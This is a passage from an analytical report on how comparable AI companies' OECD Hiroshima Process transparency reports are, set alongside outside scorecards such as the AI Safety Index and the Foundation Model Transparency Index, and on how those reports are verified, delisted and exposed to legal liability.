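Companies also chose different things to write about. Thirteen described practices across the whole company, ten mixed company policies with information about particular models, and one wrote mainly about a model. OpenAI gave model-level detail about GPT-4o, reporting that before launch it worked with more than 100 outside testers who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. Those numbers are useful, but they cover only one launch. A company that says it tests all its models with outside experts makes a broader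 and vaguer claim, and a reader can't tell from the two statements which company tests more.

Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers, six as deployers, and the other ten took a mixed or different approach. "Testing" in these reports may therefore refer to different activities, such as a developer probing an unfinished model for dangerous abilities or a deployer trying out a supplier's chatbot for a few weeks.

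Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were piloting or planning. As a result, a company that labels a programme as planned can look worse than one that describes an equally unfinished programme in the present tense. Few gave numbers, such as error rates or test scores, that would help a reader judge whether a practice worked. Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the wording of the OECD's questions. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer fully without describing what it does.

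In *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, a comment for the news service MLex, Hersey (2025) noted that the OECD's own analysis of 20 reports had found wide variation, partly because the reporting tool was so unstructured. If the tool produced some of the variation, a reader can't tell how much of it reflects real differences between companies.

Some answers can be compared, though, because they refer to the same outside document. In question 4h, the OECD asks whether companies use international standards to manage AI risk. Google reported that Google Cloud, the Gemini app and Google Workspace had certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Microsoft reported the same certificate for Microsoft 365 Copilot and its chat version. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing the standard "for future alignment". Readers can therefore tell which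 of the three companies had the certificate in April 2025, and for which products.

Anthropic had announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, but in its answer to question 4h it only refers readers to its Trust Center for a list of certifications. Someone who relied only on the reports would therefore have ranked Anthropic wrongly even on this point. The certificate also covers how a company organises its work on AI, so a company that holds one can still release an unsafe model.

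### The argument over flexibility

The OECD deliberately allowed this variety by setting no page limit and letting each organisation choose its scope and level of detail. The case for this flexibility, as Bogen and colleagues set it out, is that organisations of very different sizes and kinds can take part, whereas a single rigid form would be irrelevant, impossible or misleading for some. A company that sells business software, for example, may have little to say about choosing training data if its customers control the data. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees, used its report to describe how it advises clients.

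If the OECD had instead required every organisation to state how many safety researchers it employs, the consultancy would have entered zero, and a frontier developer that had closed its safety team might have done the same. Accountants warn about this kind of false uniformity, in which identical figures describe quite different situations.

Industry has supported letting companies decide what to report. In its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025), Business at OECD, which represents business federations in the OECD's discussions, welcomed a common format that companies would fill in voluntarily and at their own discretion. It argued that this could make their measures easier to compare. This was a prediction, because the statement was published on 14 April 2025, the day before OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported.

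The prediction was only partly right. A common format puts answers in the same order, and the ISO example shows how useful that can be. But the companies chose their own scope and level of detail, and whether to answer directly, which removed much of the benefit.

Business at OECD also described the framework as aimed specifically at organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. That weakens the case for flexibility, which depends on respondents being very different from one another. A Korean school and a telecoms operator need different questions from OpenAI, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all train large general-purpose models, test them before release and sell access to them. They could all state how many outside groups tested their latest model and for how long.

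Flexibility can also discourage organisations from reporting. People told Bogen and colleagues that deciding what to include, and how to measure and present it, makes a report take longer, and small firms in particular may lack the staff and policy knowledge to do this. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that informed the framework's design, fewer than half went on to file a report.

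Companies' incentives to report also depend on whether readers can compare their reports. A company with unusually strong practices gains little if its report looks much like everyone else's. Bogen and colleagues suggest that some companies with weaker practices may resist closer comparison because it would expose their gaps. Companies' calls for flexibility therefore warrant some caution, even when the reasons given are good.

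Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the reporting organisations about how far their reports could be compared. Most were Japanese companies, but four were American. The researchers then held a consultation meeting. According to Bogen and colleagues, the participants had different reasons for taking part and worried about the trade-off between flexibility and standardisation. They also objected when the researchers proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports.

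Self-interest could explain the objection to scoring, since few companies would volunteer for a scheme that might publicly give them a low score. But the first-round reports also support the objection. A scorer would have had to compare Microsoft's 60 pages with Anthropic's 10, and company-wide policies with tests of a single model, so the ranking would largely have reflected how each company chose to fill in the form. The objection is much weaker if companies answer the same precise questions.

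The Tokyo interviews cover only organisations that had already agreed to report. They can show what those organisations will accept, but not what would persuade Meta or xAI to take part, or what a customer needs to know to choose between two suppliers. Bogen and colleagues deliberately included policymakers, civil society groups and organisations that had not reported.

Their recommendations fall between the two positions. They favour a mix of structured and open questions, some quantitative measures, a set of minimum expectations, and short examples of good answers. They want companies to answer within the form, even if that means copying text from their websites, and to add a brief explanation to any link. Copying the text would take a company like Anthropic very little effort and would preserve what it said on the day it filed. They also suggest a separate, lighter version of the framework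 for organisations that would struggle with some of the questions, so that the OECD doesn't have to lower its expectations for everyone.

The OECD had heard similar requests early on. Its *Shaping trustworthy AI*, a review of the first 19 reports, listed ways to improve the form, including structured response options, drop-down menus, clearer guidance and separate modules for different roles.

### Question 6c, side by side

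The answers to question 6c, on joint projects and research investments in AI safety, show how these problems combine. The table below covers only that question and shows what OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google wrote in April 2025.

| | Direct answer | Named project | Named partner | Amount | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | None | None | None | None | None |
| Anthropic | No | None | None | None | None | None |
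| Microsoft | Yes | AI & Society Fellows | None | None | 2023, for the network behind it | None |
| Google | Yes | Academic Research Awards | None | None | October 2024 | None |

Excluding the first column, only four of the twenty cells are filled. The table leaves out some examples that Microsoft adds at the end of its answer, and these may fill some of the blanks.

The rows for Microsoft and Google are nearly identical, although Microsoft's programme is a fellowship on AI and society and Google's is a set of academic awards that also covers subjects far from safety. The rows for OpenAI and Anthropic are identical, although one probably results from a copying error and the other from a deliberate choice.

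OpenAI's reference leads to an answer that mentions its $2 million education fund with Microsoft. If a reader counted that fund, OpenAI would be the only company in the table with an amount of money, even though the fund isn't for safety research and OpenAI didn't answer the question.

The picture changes again if the search takes in the whole of each company's report.

| | Named project | Named partner | Amount | Date | Result |
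|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity Grant Program | METR and Apollo Research | $2m, for AI education | August 2024 | Outside tests of the o1 model |
| Anthropic | None | Frontier Model Forum | None | None | None |
| Microsoft | National AI Research Resource pilot | National Science Foundation | $20m in computing credits | January 2024 | 38 grants |
| Google | AI Safety Fund | Frontier Model Forum | $10m, shared with others | October 2024 | AILuminate safety benchmark |

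Sixteen of the twenty cells now have an entry. Most of the blanks in the first table were therefore due to where companies put their information. OpenAI, which had looked completely inactive, now has an entry in every column.

All of these programmes cost money, so a missing amount means that the company did not report it, and the OECD did not ask for it. Similarly, Google's answer to 6c names no partner because it leaves out the names of the researchers who received its awards. A missing result is harder to interpret. Microsoft describes one of its fellowship projects, on how to regulate AI, only by its aims, so the project may not have had any findings to report in April 2025.

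Anthropic's row is still almost empty, but the company had paid into the same AI Safety Fund that Google names. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which also donated, mentions the fund in its answers on research, so only Google got credit among the three companies that took part.

A blank in either table is not good evidence that a company did no work. A company that did nothing could also file the same answer as Anthropic, and readers could not tell the two apart from the form. The OECD could easily fix much of this by having companies that leave something out choose between "none", "not disclosed" and "answered elsewhere". TELUS Digital's "not applicable" was more informative than a blank.

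Even the fuller table isn't a fair comparison of effort. Only Microsoft's row describes a single programme from start to finish, and that programme supports AI research in general. Google's row combines three separate activities and OpenAI's combines four, so a reader could mistake OpenAI's row for a description of one well-documented project.

### What version 2.0 changes

In version 2.0, organisations begin by ticking their role as model developer, application developer or deployer. This removes one obstacle that Bogen and colleagues found, because readers no longer have to guess whether a company is writing about models it trains or products it buys. Readers comparing model developers can, for example, leave out the transport operator RATP.

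Separating the roles does little to make the answers in the tables above easier to compare. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google were all model developers in 2025, yet their answers to 6c could not be compared. Large companies also have several roles at once. Microsoft trains models, builds them into its products and uses AI in its own operations, so even if it ticks all three boxes, a reader may not know which role a particular written answer covers.

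Readers also can't yet make full use of the new information, because the OECD lets them browse the reports only by keyword, country or reporting period. Bogen and colleagues had recommended filters for type of organisation, size and topic. Without a filter for type of organisation, a reader who wants only the model developers has to open the reports one by one.

The tick boxes matter more than the roles. The grid on collaboration is now the closest match to 6c. The next table shows how the two forms treat each kind of information. It does not include any company's answers.

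| | First questionnaire, 6c | Version 2.0, collaboration grid |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Companies could refer readers elsewhere | Companies tick kinds of partner |
| Named project | Optional | Optional, in the written examples |
| Named partner | Optional | Kind of partner ticked, name optional |
| Amount | Not requested | Not requested |
| Date | Not requested | Standing or occasional, with no date requested |
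| Result | Not requested | Not requested |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all filed reports in October 2026. Each should have given a direct answer in the grid, and a mistake like OpenAI's is much less likely to leave a whole subject out of a report. The names of projects and partners, and any amounts or results, still appear only if the company chose to write them in the open field. That field is the better place to start comparing the three reports, because the ticks are likely to look much the same.

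An unticked box is also better evidence that a company does not follow a practice than an omission from a free-text answer, because the company was at least shown the practice on a list and did not claim it. It may still have overlooked the item or decided that the information was confidential.

But a tick has the same weakness as the two "yes" answers to question 1d, and on its own it doesn't distinguish an established practice from a pilot. Version 2.0 makes companies with the same practices less likely to look different, but it is also more likely to hide real differences. That suits the OECD, which wants to know how common a practice is, but not a customer or regulator trying to choose between two frontier developers, because the developers will probably tick most of the same boxes.

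The other obstacles to comparison are smaller but remain. Tick boxes should reduce the differences in length, because a company no longer needs several paragraphs to show that it has a practice. The new box for research not tied to a particular model helps a little with scope. The written fields can still have the old problems, including links to pages that later change.

Version 2.0 also makes it harder to compare a company's report with its own earlier one. A practice that first appears in a 2026 report may be one the company already followed but the earlier form didn't ask about. When accounting rules change, companies usually restate the previous year's figures under the new rules so that readers can see what changed. The OECD could similarly ask returning organisations to mark which of the practices they tick were already in place in 2025. Bogen and colleagues recommended a stable core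 of questions, with other parts that the OECD could update, which would avoid the same break at the next revision.

Microsoft helped to develop version 2.0, but IT Brief Australia reported that the company still sees consistent measurement as a major gap and argues that nobody can properly assess progress if each organisation measures differently. Shared tests might close that gap in a way that tick boxes can't, for the same reason that the ISO certificates were easy to compare. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all say in their 2025 reports that they work with MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark. If each reported its latest model's result on that benchmark, with the test version and the safeguards in use, readers would have at least one safety measure on which differences between the companies were likely to be real.

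## What do outside scorecards add?

Outside researchers can use scorecards to compare companies without waiting for better reports. They look for evidence on the same fixed list of indicators for every company and score it by the same rule. Differences in report length, such as 10 pages versus 60, don't prevent a comparison, and a wrong cross-reference like OpenAI's matters little because the scorers look beyond a single form. The drawback is that the scorers make the choices that companies make on the Hiroshima form. They decide which practices to count, how much weight to give each and what to do when they find no evidence.

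Three scorecards rate the large AI developers individually. Two wider studies cover listed companies in general, few of which train large models.

### Promises to the White House

The White House collected voluntary commitments from AI companies but set up no system for checking them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. It counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, which excluded leaks and press reports.

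The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than a year before it.

The seventh commitment, to prioritise research on the societal risks of AI, is the closest to the Hiroshima research-and-investment questions. Its four indicators are whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of its products), advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

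| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Google |
| 75% | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce |
| 50% | Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Palantir |
| 25% | Adobe, Nvidia, Scale AI, Stability AI |

Readers can learn little about research from these scores. Only one of the four indicators concerns safety research itself, and 12 of the 16 companies passed it. Amazon passed because it had shared tools for building safeguards and running safety tests, and Anthropic passed because it had a research programme that includes interpretability. A pass therefore has the same weakness as a tick on the OECD's form. Google got its perfect score because it passed the indicator on trust and safety teams, which Inflection was the only other company to pass. Anthropic scored below Salesforce on a commitment about research into AI's risks because the scorers found no evidence that Anthropic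 had advanced privacy.

Adobe failed the research indicator because the scorers did not count its work on fairness as safety research. The OECD would have accepted the same work under question 6a.

The scorers were also inconsistent about indicators that don't apply to a company. They gave full marks on watermarking to companies that make no audio or images, but zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) to companies that largely don't develop models. Anthropic got four of its 24 points from the watermarking indicators. Without them, it would have 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent. Wang and colleagues recognise the underlying problem and recommend that governments tailor future commitments to each company's role.

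Their results contain at least one error. Their text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero on protecting model weights, but their table gives it full marks. This discrepancy explains why they report two averages for that commitment, 17 and 23 per cent.

Two people scored each company separately before the whole team settled the differences. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76 per cent. Two people who each said yes at random about half of the time would agree on about half of the answers, so 76 per cent is weaker agreement than it may seem. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. For example, the commitment to "advance privacy" does not specify what a company must do, so a longer search for evidence would not settle whether a company had met it.

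### Grades for safety research

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses grades from A to F instead of yes-or-no answers. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, press reports, outside test results and a survey they ran. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, which contain 37 indicators in total. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

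The institute places research in a domain called existential safety, which covers preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The domain's four indicators are a company's technical safety research, its support for outside researchers, its strategy for controlling such systems, and its monitoring of the AI it uses internally. The table shows the grades beside some of the evidence the experts received.

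| | Overall grade | Existential safety | Safety publications, 2023 to May 2026 | Funding for outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 46 | Fellowships; model credits, usually $1,000 each |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 28 | $7.5m to The Alignment Project; credits up to $1,000 |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 40 | A fund paying $5m to $15m a year |
| Meta | D+ | F | 9 | None found |
| Z.ai | D- | F | 0 | None found |
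| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | 4 | None found |
| xAI | F | F | 0 | None found |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0 | None found |
| Mistral | F | F | 0 | None found |

The evidence in outside scorecards is more useful than their grades. It includes the size of OpenAI's contribution to The Alignment Project, which readers could not work out from the fund's published total. The grades don't show most of the differences in the companies' research. Anthropic and OpenAI both got D+, although Anthropic had published far more, and Meta got the same F as companies with no safety publications. The experts marked every company down for lacking a credible plan to control highly capable AI, and this seems to have affected the grades more than the research did.

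Research also has little weight in the overall grade. If the experts gave the four indicators equal weight, the two on research would make up one-twelfth of a company's final score. The true share is unknown, because each expert could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

Almost any weighting of the six domains would leave the top three companies in the same order, because Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. Lower positions depend more on the weights. Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, and it would overtake Meta if the institute put enough weight on current harms, where Z.ai got a C- and Meta got a D-.

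Some of the evidence on funding is incomplete or poorly sourced. The institute leaves out the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all paid into it. It links to a third party's website instead of Google's for Google DeepMind's own fund, the largest in the table. The stated range of $5 million to $15 million a year is too wide to show whether Google spends more than its rivals.

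The survey had 35 questions, and five of the nine companies answered it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. They also took the top five places. Companies with better practices may be more willing to reply, but replying can also raise a grade directly, because it gives the experts more evidence and is itself one of the indicators. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. The missing reply can't explain the whole fall, since the experts also criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexualised images of minors.

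The Future of Life Institute's survey does cover subjects that the OECD leaves out. It asked companies about their financial ties to the outside groups that test their models, whereas the OECD asks only what kinds of partner a company has. The experts noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay these testers, which limits the testers' independence. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testing of a model finished only after staff had been using it widely for some time. This helps readers judge how much protection outside testing provides.

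Participation in the Hiroshima reporting framework is another indicator in the index, so the index is not a fully independent check on the Hiroshima reports. The institute calls the submissions of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all "substantive", even though Anthropic's consists mostly of references to other web pages. The index also rewards companies whose leaders endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, though a company could reject that policy and still do excellent safety research.

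### Energy, computing and cost

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, measured something narrower: whether companies disclose particular facts about their main model. Their index, published in December 2025, covers 13 developers and has 100 indicators. Several of these ask for the kind of figure that the OECD does not request:

- the energy and water used in the final training run, and the resulting carbon emissions
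- the computing power used to build the model, including experiments
- how the company divides its computing power among the teams that build and release the model
- the cost of building the model
- how outside researchers can get free credits to use it

The question about how companies divide computing power is especially relevant because a full answer might reveal how much their safety teams receive. That figure would be similar in kind to the share Anthropic has published.

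The environmental indicators cover only the final training run, so a company could score on all of them without disclosing the electricity it uses to answer customers' prompts. The index also awards points for disclosure, not performance, so a developer that reports very high energy use gets the same point as one that reports very low use.

The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the three editions of the index, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy.

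The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has got worse. But part of the fall is due to changes in the index itself. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that produces it, explains in a summary of the results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that it changed the indicators and set stricter standards for several of them. A company that disclosed the same facts in both years could therefore have lost points.

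Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence. In 2024 AI21 reported using 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours to train its model, with emissions of between 2 and 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The upper end of that wide emissions range fits ordinary grid electricity and the lower end fits almost carbon-free power, so AI21 may have been allowing for both methods of carbon accounting. In 2025 it gave no such figures for its newer model, so readers knew less about its energy use than a year earlier, although the company still had the third-highest score in the index.

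Scores also depend on how much work a company puts into reporting. The researchers asked companies to prepare their own transparency reports, and those that did scored considerably higher on average. For six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, the researchers collected the information themselves. They used an AI agent to look for material they had missed, and people reviewed everything it found. Effort doesn't fully explain the scores, since Anthropic still finished fourth, ahead of Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which had all written their own reports.

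One of the index's lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, took a job at Google in October 2025. The team had finished the scores by then, and another member reviewed his contributions independently.

### Companies that mostly use AI

Disclosure by AI developers looks less sparse when compared with what other large companies publish. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and checked them for 24 kinds of AI risk. A language model classified the relevant passages, and people reviewed the result for each company and risk.

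Of the 100 largest companies, 32 per cent did not acknowledge any AI risk. The researchers estimate that the share is 62 per cent among the largest 1,000, with a margin of error of eight percentage points. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

The study can't measure research or investment, but it shows which risks companies acknowledge. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination and only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Much of the safety research at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind is about misalignment. The low figure is partly due to the sample, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because they were not listed on the stock market when Saeri and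 colleagues drew it in December 2025. The sample also can't contain many general-purpose developers, so a few companies could change both percentages considerably.

An acknowledgement counted even if the company described no response to the risk, so the figures don't show how many companies act on the risks they name. Saeri and colleagues want reporting frameworks to include questions about which risks a company faces and which of its measures address each one. This would also help with the Hiroshima answers. For example, Microsoft's long list of research projects would be easier to judge if each entry named the risk it was meant to reduce.

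The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Some of the companies the study examined also fund the research group. The researchers say none of these companies influenced the results, and they have published their data and code so others can repeat the analysis.

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, examined whether such statements contain anything specific. They used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK-listed companies. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8 per cent in 2020 to 41.2 per cent in 2025. But only 4.3 per cent of the 2025 reports had risk disclosure that the researchers rated as substantive, meaning it explained how the harm could arise and gave concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets.

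Their example of a substantive passage describes a company that spends £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with EU law by a set date. A sentence like this would have improved almost every first-round answer on research and investment, because it gives an amount, a purpose and a deadline.

The 4.3 per cent figure probably understates how many reports contain something specific, because Jaworski and Sutton gave each report the rating that most of its passages received. A report with one detailed passage and three vague ones therefore counts as vague. Only 2.9 per cent of the 2025 reports mentioned an environmental risk from AI, up from none in 2020.

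The headline trend is more reliable than these details. When the researchers checked the language model against 474 passages labelled by a person, it found 97 per cent of the mentions of AI risk, and 82 per cent of the passages it marked as mentioning a risk did so. It was much less accurate at sorting risks into categories such as environmental or workforce harm. The check was somewhat biased in the model's favour, because one person wrote all the labels and then reconsidered those that differed from the model's.

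### When silence counts as failure

A zero on an indicator from Wang and colleagues can mean that a company did nothing, kept its work private or published something the scorers missed. They point out that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score badly.

Giving zeros for missing evidence can change the order of the companies. For each zero, the scorers recorded whether they had found too little evidence or had found relevant work that didn't qualify. The table uses this distinction to show a range for each of four companies' scores for research on societal risks. The top of each range is the score the company would get if it had in fact done everything for which the scorers found too little evidence.

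| | Met | Too little evidence | Did not qualify | Published score | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon | 3 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 75–100% |
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 50–100% |
| Adobe | 1 | 2 | 1 | 25% | 25–75% |

Google, Amazon and Anthropic could all deserve full marks, so the published 50-point gap between Google and Anthropic may reflect only what each company chose to write down. The scorers could easily publish ranges like these beside the single score, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects the company's practices or a lack of evidence.

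There is still a good argument for scoring non-disclosure as failure. If scorers gave companies the benefit of the doubt, a company could protect its score by publishing nothing. The companies had also made their promises in public, and it takes little effort to publish a sentence confirming that a programme exists. This argument is weaker for security, where details about how a company guards its models could help someone steal them.

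Wan and colleagues can fairly give zero for silence in the transparency index, because the index measures disclosure. For the same reason, a low score does not prove poor safety. Companies can also earn credit for a negative answer. In 2024, for example, several gained points by stating that they did not use human workers to create training data.

The Future of Life Institute has a harder problem because it grades safety but relies mainly on public information. It admits that it often can't tell whether a company has weak practices or just discloses little. Its experts didn't always agree on how to interpret missing information. On whistleblowing, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies.

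Scorecards that rely on public documents may become less accurate as companies disclose more to governments in private. A company that fully reports its safety research to a regulator, but not to the public, could score no better than one that doesn't report it at all. Partnership on AI observes in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* that developers increasingly share information with governments privately, and that recent laws and voluntary commitments encourage this.

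### Where the scorecards disagree

Several companies appear in more than one of the three scorecards that rate developers.

| | White House commitments (of 16) | Transparency index (of 13) | AI Safety Index (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1st | 7th | 2nd |
| Anthropic | 2nd | 4th | 1st |
| Google | 3rd | 5th | 3rd |
| Amazon | Joint 5th | 6th | Not rated |
| Meta | Joint 5th | 9th | 4th |
| IBM | 7th | 1st | Not rated |
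| DeepSeek | Not rated | 8th | 8th |
| Alibaba | Not rated | 10th | 6th |
| Mistral | Not rated | 11th | 9th |
| xAI | Not rated | Joint 12th | 7th |

The transparency index and the AI Safety Index rank the eight companies they share in a fairly similar order. The rank correlation is 0.79, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Most of this agreement comes from both indexes ranking Anthropic, OpenAI and Google above the other five.

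Among these eight companies, DeepSeek's rank differs most between the two measures, at fourth for transparency and seventh for safety. It releases its models for anyone to download, which earns points for openness, but the experts gave it an F for having no published safety framework. xAI does better on safety than on transparency, partly because it has a framework, although the experts found the framework weak.

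The transparency index and the White House scores hardly agree. Across the six companies that appear in both, the rank correlation is −0.26. This is surprising because Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both studies and modelled the White House scoring on the first edition of the index. Much of the disagreement comes from IBM, which ranks last of the six in one study and first in the other. Without IBM, the correlation is 0.31, which is still weak.

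IBM scored zero on the White House commitments for red teaming, protecting model weights and rewarding people who report flaws. A year later, it missed only five of the transparency index's 100 indicators. More than five of the 100 cover similar subjects, so IBM must have disclosed something about at least some of them. It may have started new work in 2025. It also wrote a report specifically for the index, whereas the White House scorers used only what they could find, so some of the earlier zeros may mean only that IBM had not published what it was doing.

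OpenAI fell from first to seventh for a different reason. Many of the White House indicators concern testing and sharing information about risks, and OpenAI met most of these. More than a third of the transparency index concerns the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, which companies such as OpenAI treat as trade secrets. Both results can be accurate, because a company can test its models thoroughly without disclosing how it made them.

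Scorecards can even rank developers in opposite orders on research. Of the four developers that Wang and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute both rated, Anthropic has the lowest score for research on societal risks, but it has the most safety publications and shares the top grade for existential safety. The societal-risk score depends on privacy and trust-and-safety teams, while the other results depend on technical research and plans for highly capable AI. Those results are more useful for deciding where to fund alignment research, but a parent worried about chatbots might care more about the societal-risk score.

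### How companies respond to being scored

Companies interviewed by the University of Tokyo opposed ranking the Hiroshima reports, and many developers decline to help with scorecards. According to Stanford CRFM, the share of contacted companies that agreed to write a transparency report fell from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025. Anthropic and Mistral both wrote one in 2024 but not in 2025. When Saeri and colleagues emailed 173 large companies to invite corrections, only 16 replied.

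A company that doesn't object to being scored may still decline to take part because it lacks the staff to answer several overlapping requests, or because it expects a low score whatever it writes. Few companies check the evidence used to score them, so mistakes about their work are more likely to go uncorrected. Companies that take part can improve their scores by publishing more. In 2024, those taking part in the transparency index released new information on an average of nearly 17 of its 100 indicators.

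Some companies had already publicly claimed to have kept their White House commitments, and the scorers rejected parts of those claims. Meta argued that it met the commitment to share information by publishing the capabilities and limits of its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that goes beyond public documents. Their reading is reasonable because the White House had asked for public reporting in a separate commitment. Meta still scored 75 per cent on information sharing.

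Salesforce claimed credit for a programme that pays people who find security flaws. The scorers refused the point because Salesforce had not stated that the programme covered its AI systems. The zero was correct if the programme excludes those systems, but if it covers them, Salesforce could have earned the point by adding one sentence to its website.

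## Who checks the answers, and does reporting change what companies do?

Nobody outside the company checks whether a Hiroshima report is true before the OECD publishes it. The company vouches for its own answers, and the OECD checks little more than whether the form is complete. Most of the pressure to be accurate comes from consumer and securities law, and from people who know enough to notice a false claim.

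### From attestation to publication

The OECD requires a company to attest only that its answers are correct to the best of its knowledge at the time of submission. This wording excuses honest mistakes and doesn't oblige the company to correct an answer that later becomes false. The attestation also carries less weight than the certificates that chief executives of American listed companies sign with their accounts, because an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

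Under the OECD's published rules, its secretariat then checks that the organisation comes from an eligible jurisdiction and has answered every question, and that its links and other supporting materials open. The OECD accepts organisations from its own member countries, members of the Global Partnership on AI, and countries that adhere to its Recommendation on AI. China is in none of these groups, which would explain why DeepSeek and Alibaba have not reported.

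A report can pass all these checks and still give readers very little information. OpenAI's first-round answer on safety collaborations referred readers to an answer about labelling AI-generated content, but it would have passed because the field wasn't empty. A link passes if the page opens, whatever the page contains.

The OECD then publishes the report in full. The disclaimer on its reports page is blunter than its rules, stating that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication. Taken literally, this excludes even a check for unanswered questions. The disclaimer is consistent with the rules only if "content" in the disclaimer means the substance of the answers. A shorter disclaimer, online in March 2026, lacked this sentence and only made organisations responsible for accuracy. Readers of a second-round report would be wise to assume that the OECD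 has not checked it.

The rules also allow the OECD to ask a company for supporting information, which the OECD will not publish. This could help the OECD check the company's answers, because a company might share a research budget that it would not put on a website. But the OECD has not published any account of using this power, and refusing a request is not among its grounds for removing a company.

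### Removal from the list

Organisations that complete a report can appear under the HAIP Brand, a page of names and logos on the OECD's website. The OECD may delist an organisation if:

- it turns out not to come from an eligible jurisdiction
- it has not completed the questionnaire in over a year
- it does not respond in time to a request for a complementary submission
- it acted in a way that is not in line with its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

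The last ground is the only one that concerns the truth of a report. It is broad enough to cover a company that reports a safety programme and then closes it, but it doesn't cover a company that honestly describes weak practices. The rules don't set out how an outsider can complain, who investigates, or whether the company can appeal. They also give companies a reason to be vague, because a company's conduct can hardly contradict an answer that only says "yes".

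There is no public sign that the OECD has delisted any organisation. All 25 first-round reports were still on its list on 30 November 2026, although nine of the organisations that filed them had not filed a new one for more than a year. This evidence is not conclusive, because the OECD could remove an organisation from the separate brand page and keep its report on the list.

The OECD has not been strict about the annual deadline. CAIDP counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026, and 19 of them had passed twelve months by then. Of the 16 organisations that reported again, only Hitachi and Infosys did so within a year. The OECD had some reason for leniency, since it didn't open version 2.0 until 28 May. The rules require a report at least every twelve months, but the OECD (2026) said in its launch press release that organisations are "invited" to update theirs annually. If the OECD won't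 enforce a deadline that is easy to check, it seems unlikely to investigate whether a company's research matches its report.

### Legal liability for false answers

A false answer could still get a company into legal trouble, although no court appears to have ruled on a Hiroshima report.

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It has often used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, including promises no law required them to make. A company therefore can't defend a false claim by saying that the reporting framework is voluntary.

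The closest precedent may be a case against Nike. In the 1990s the company defended conditions in its suppliers' factories in press releases and in letters to university leaders. Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued under the state's consumer laws, alleging that the statements were false. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that they were commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech, so the case could go ahead. Nike settled for $1.5 million the following year, before any court had decided whether its statements were true. Like Nike's letters, a Hiroshima report is a company's account of its own conduct. Companies publish it partly to reassure customers, although it isn't an advertisement.

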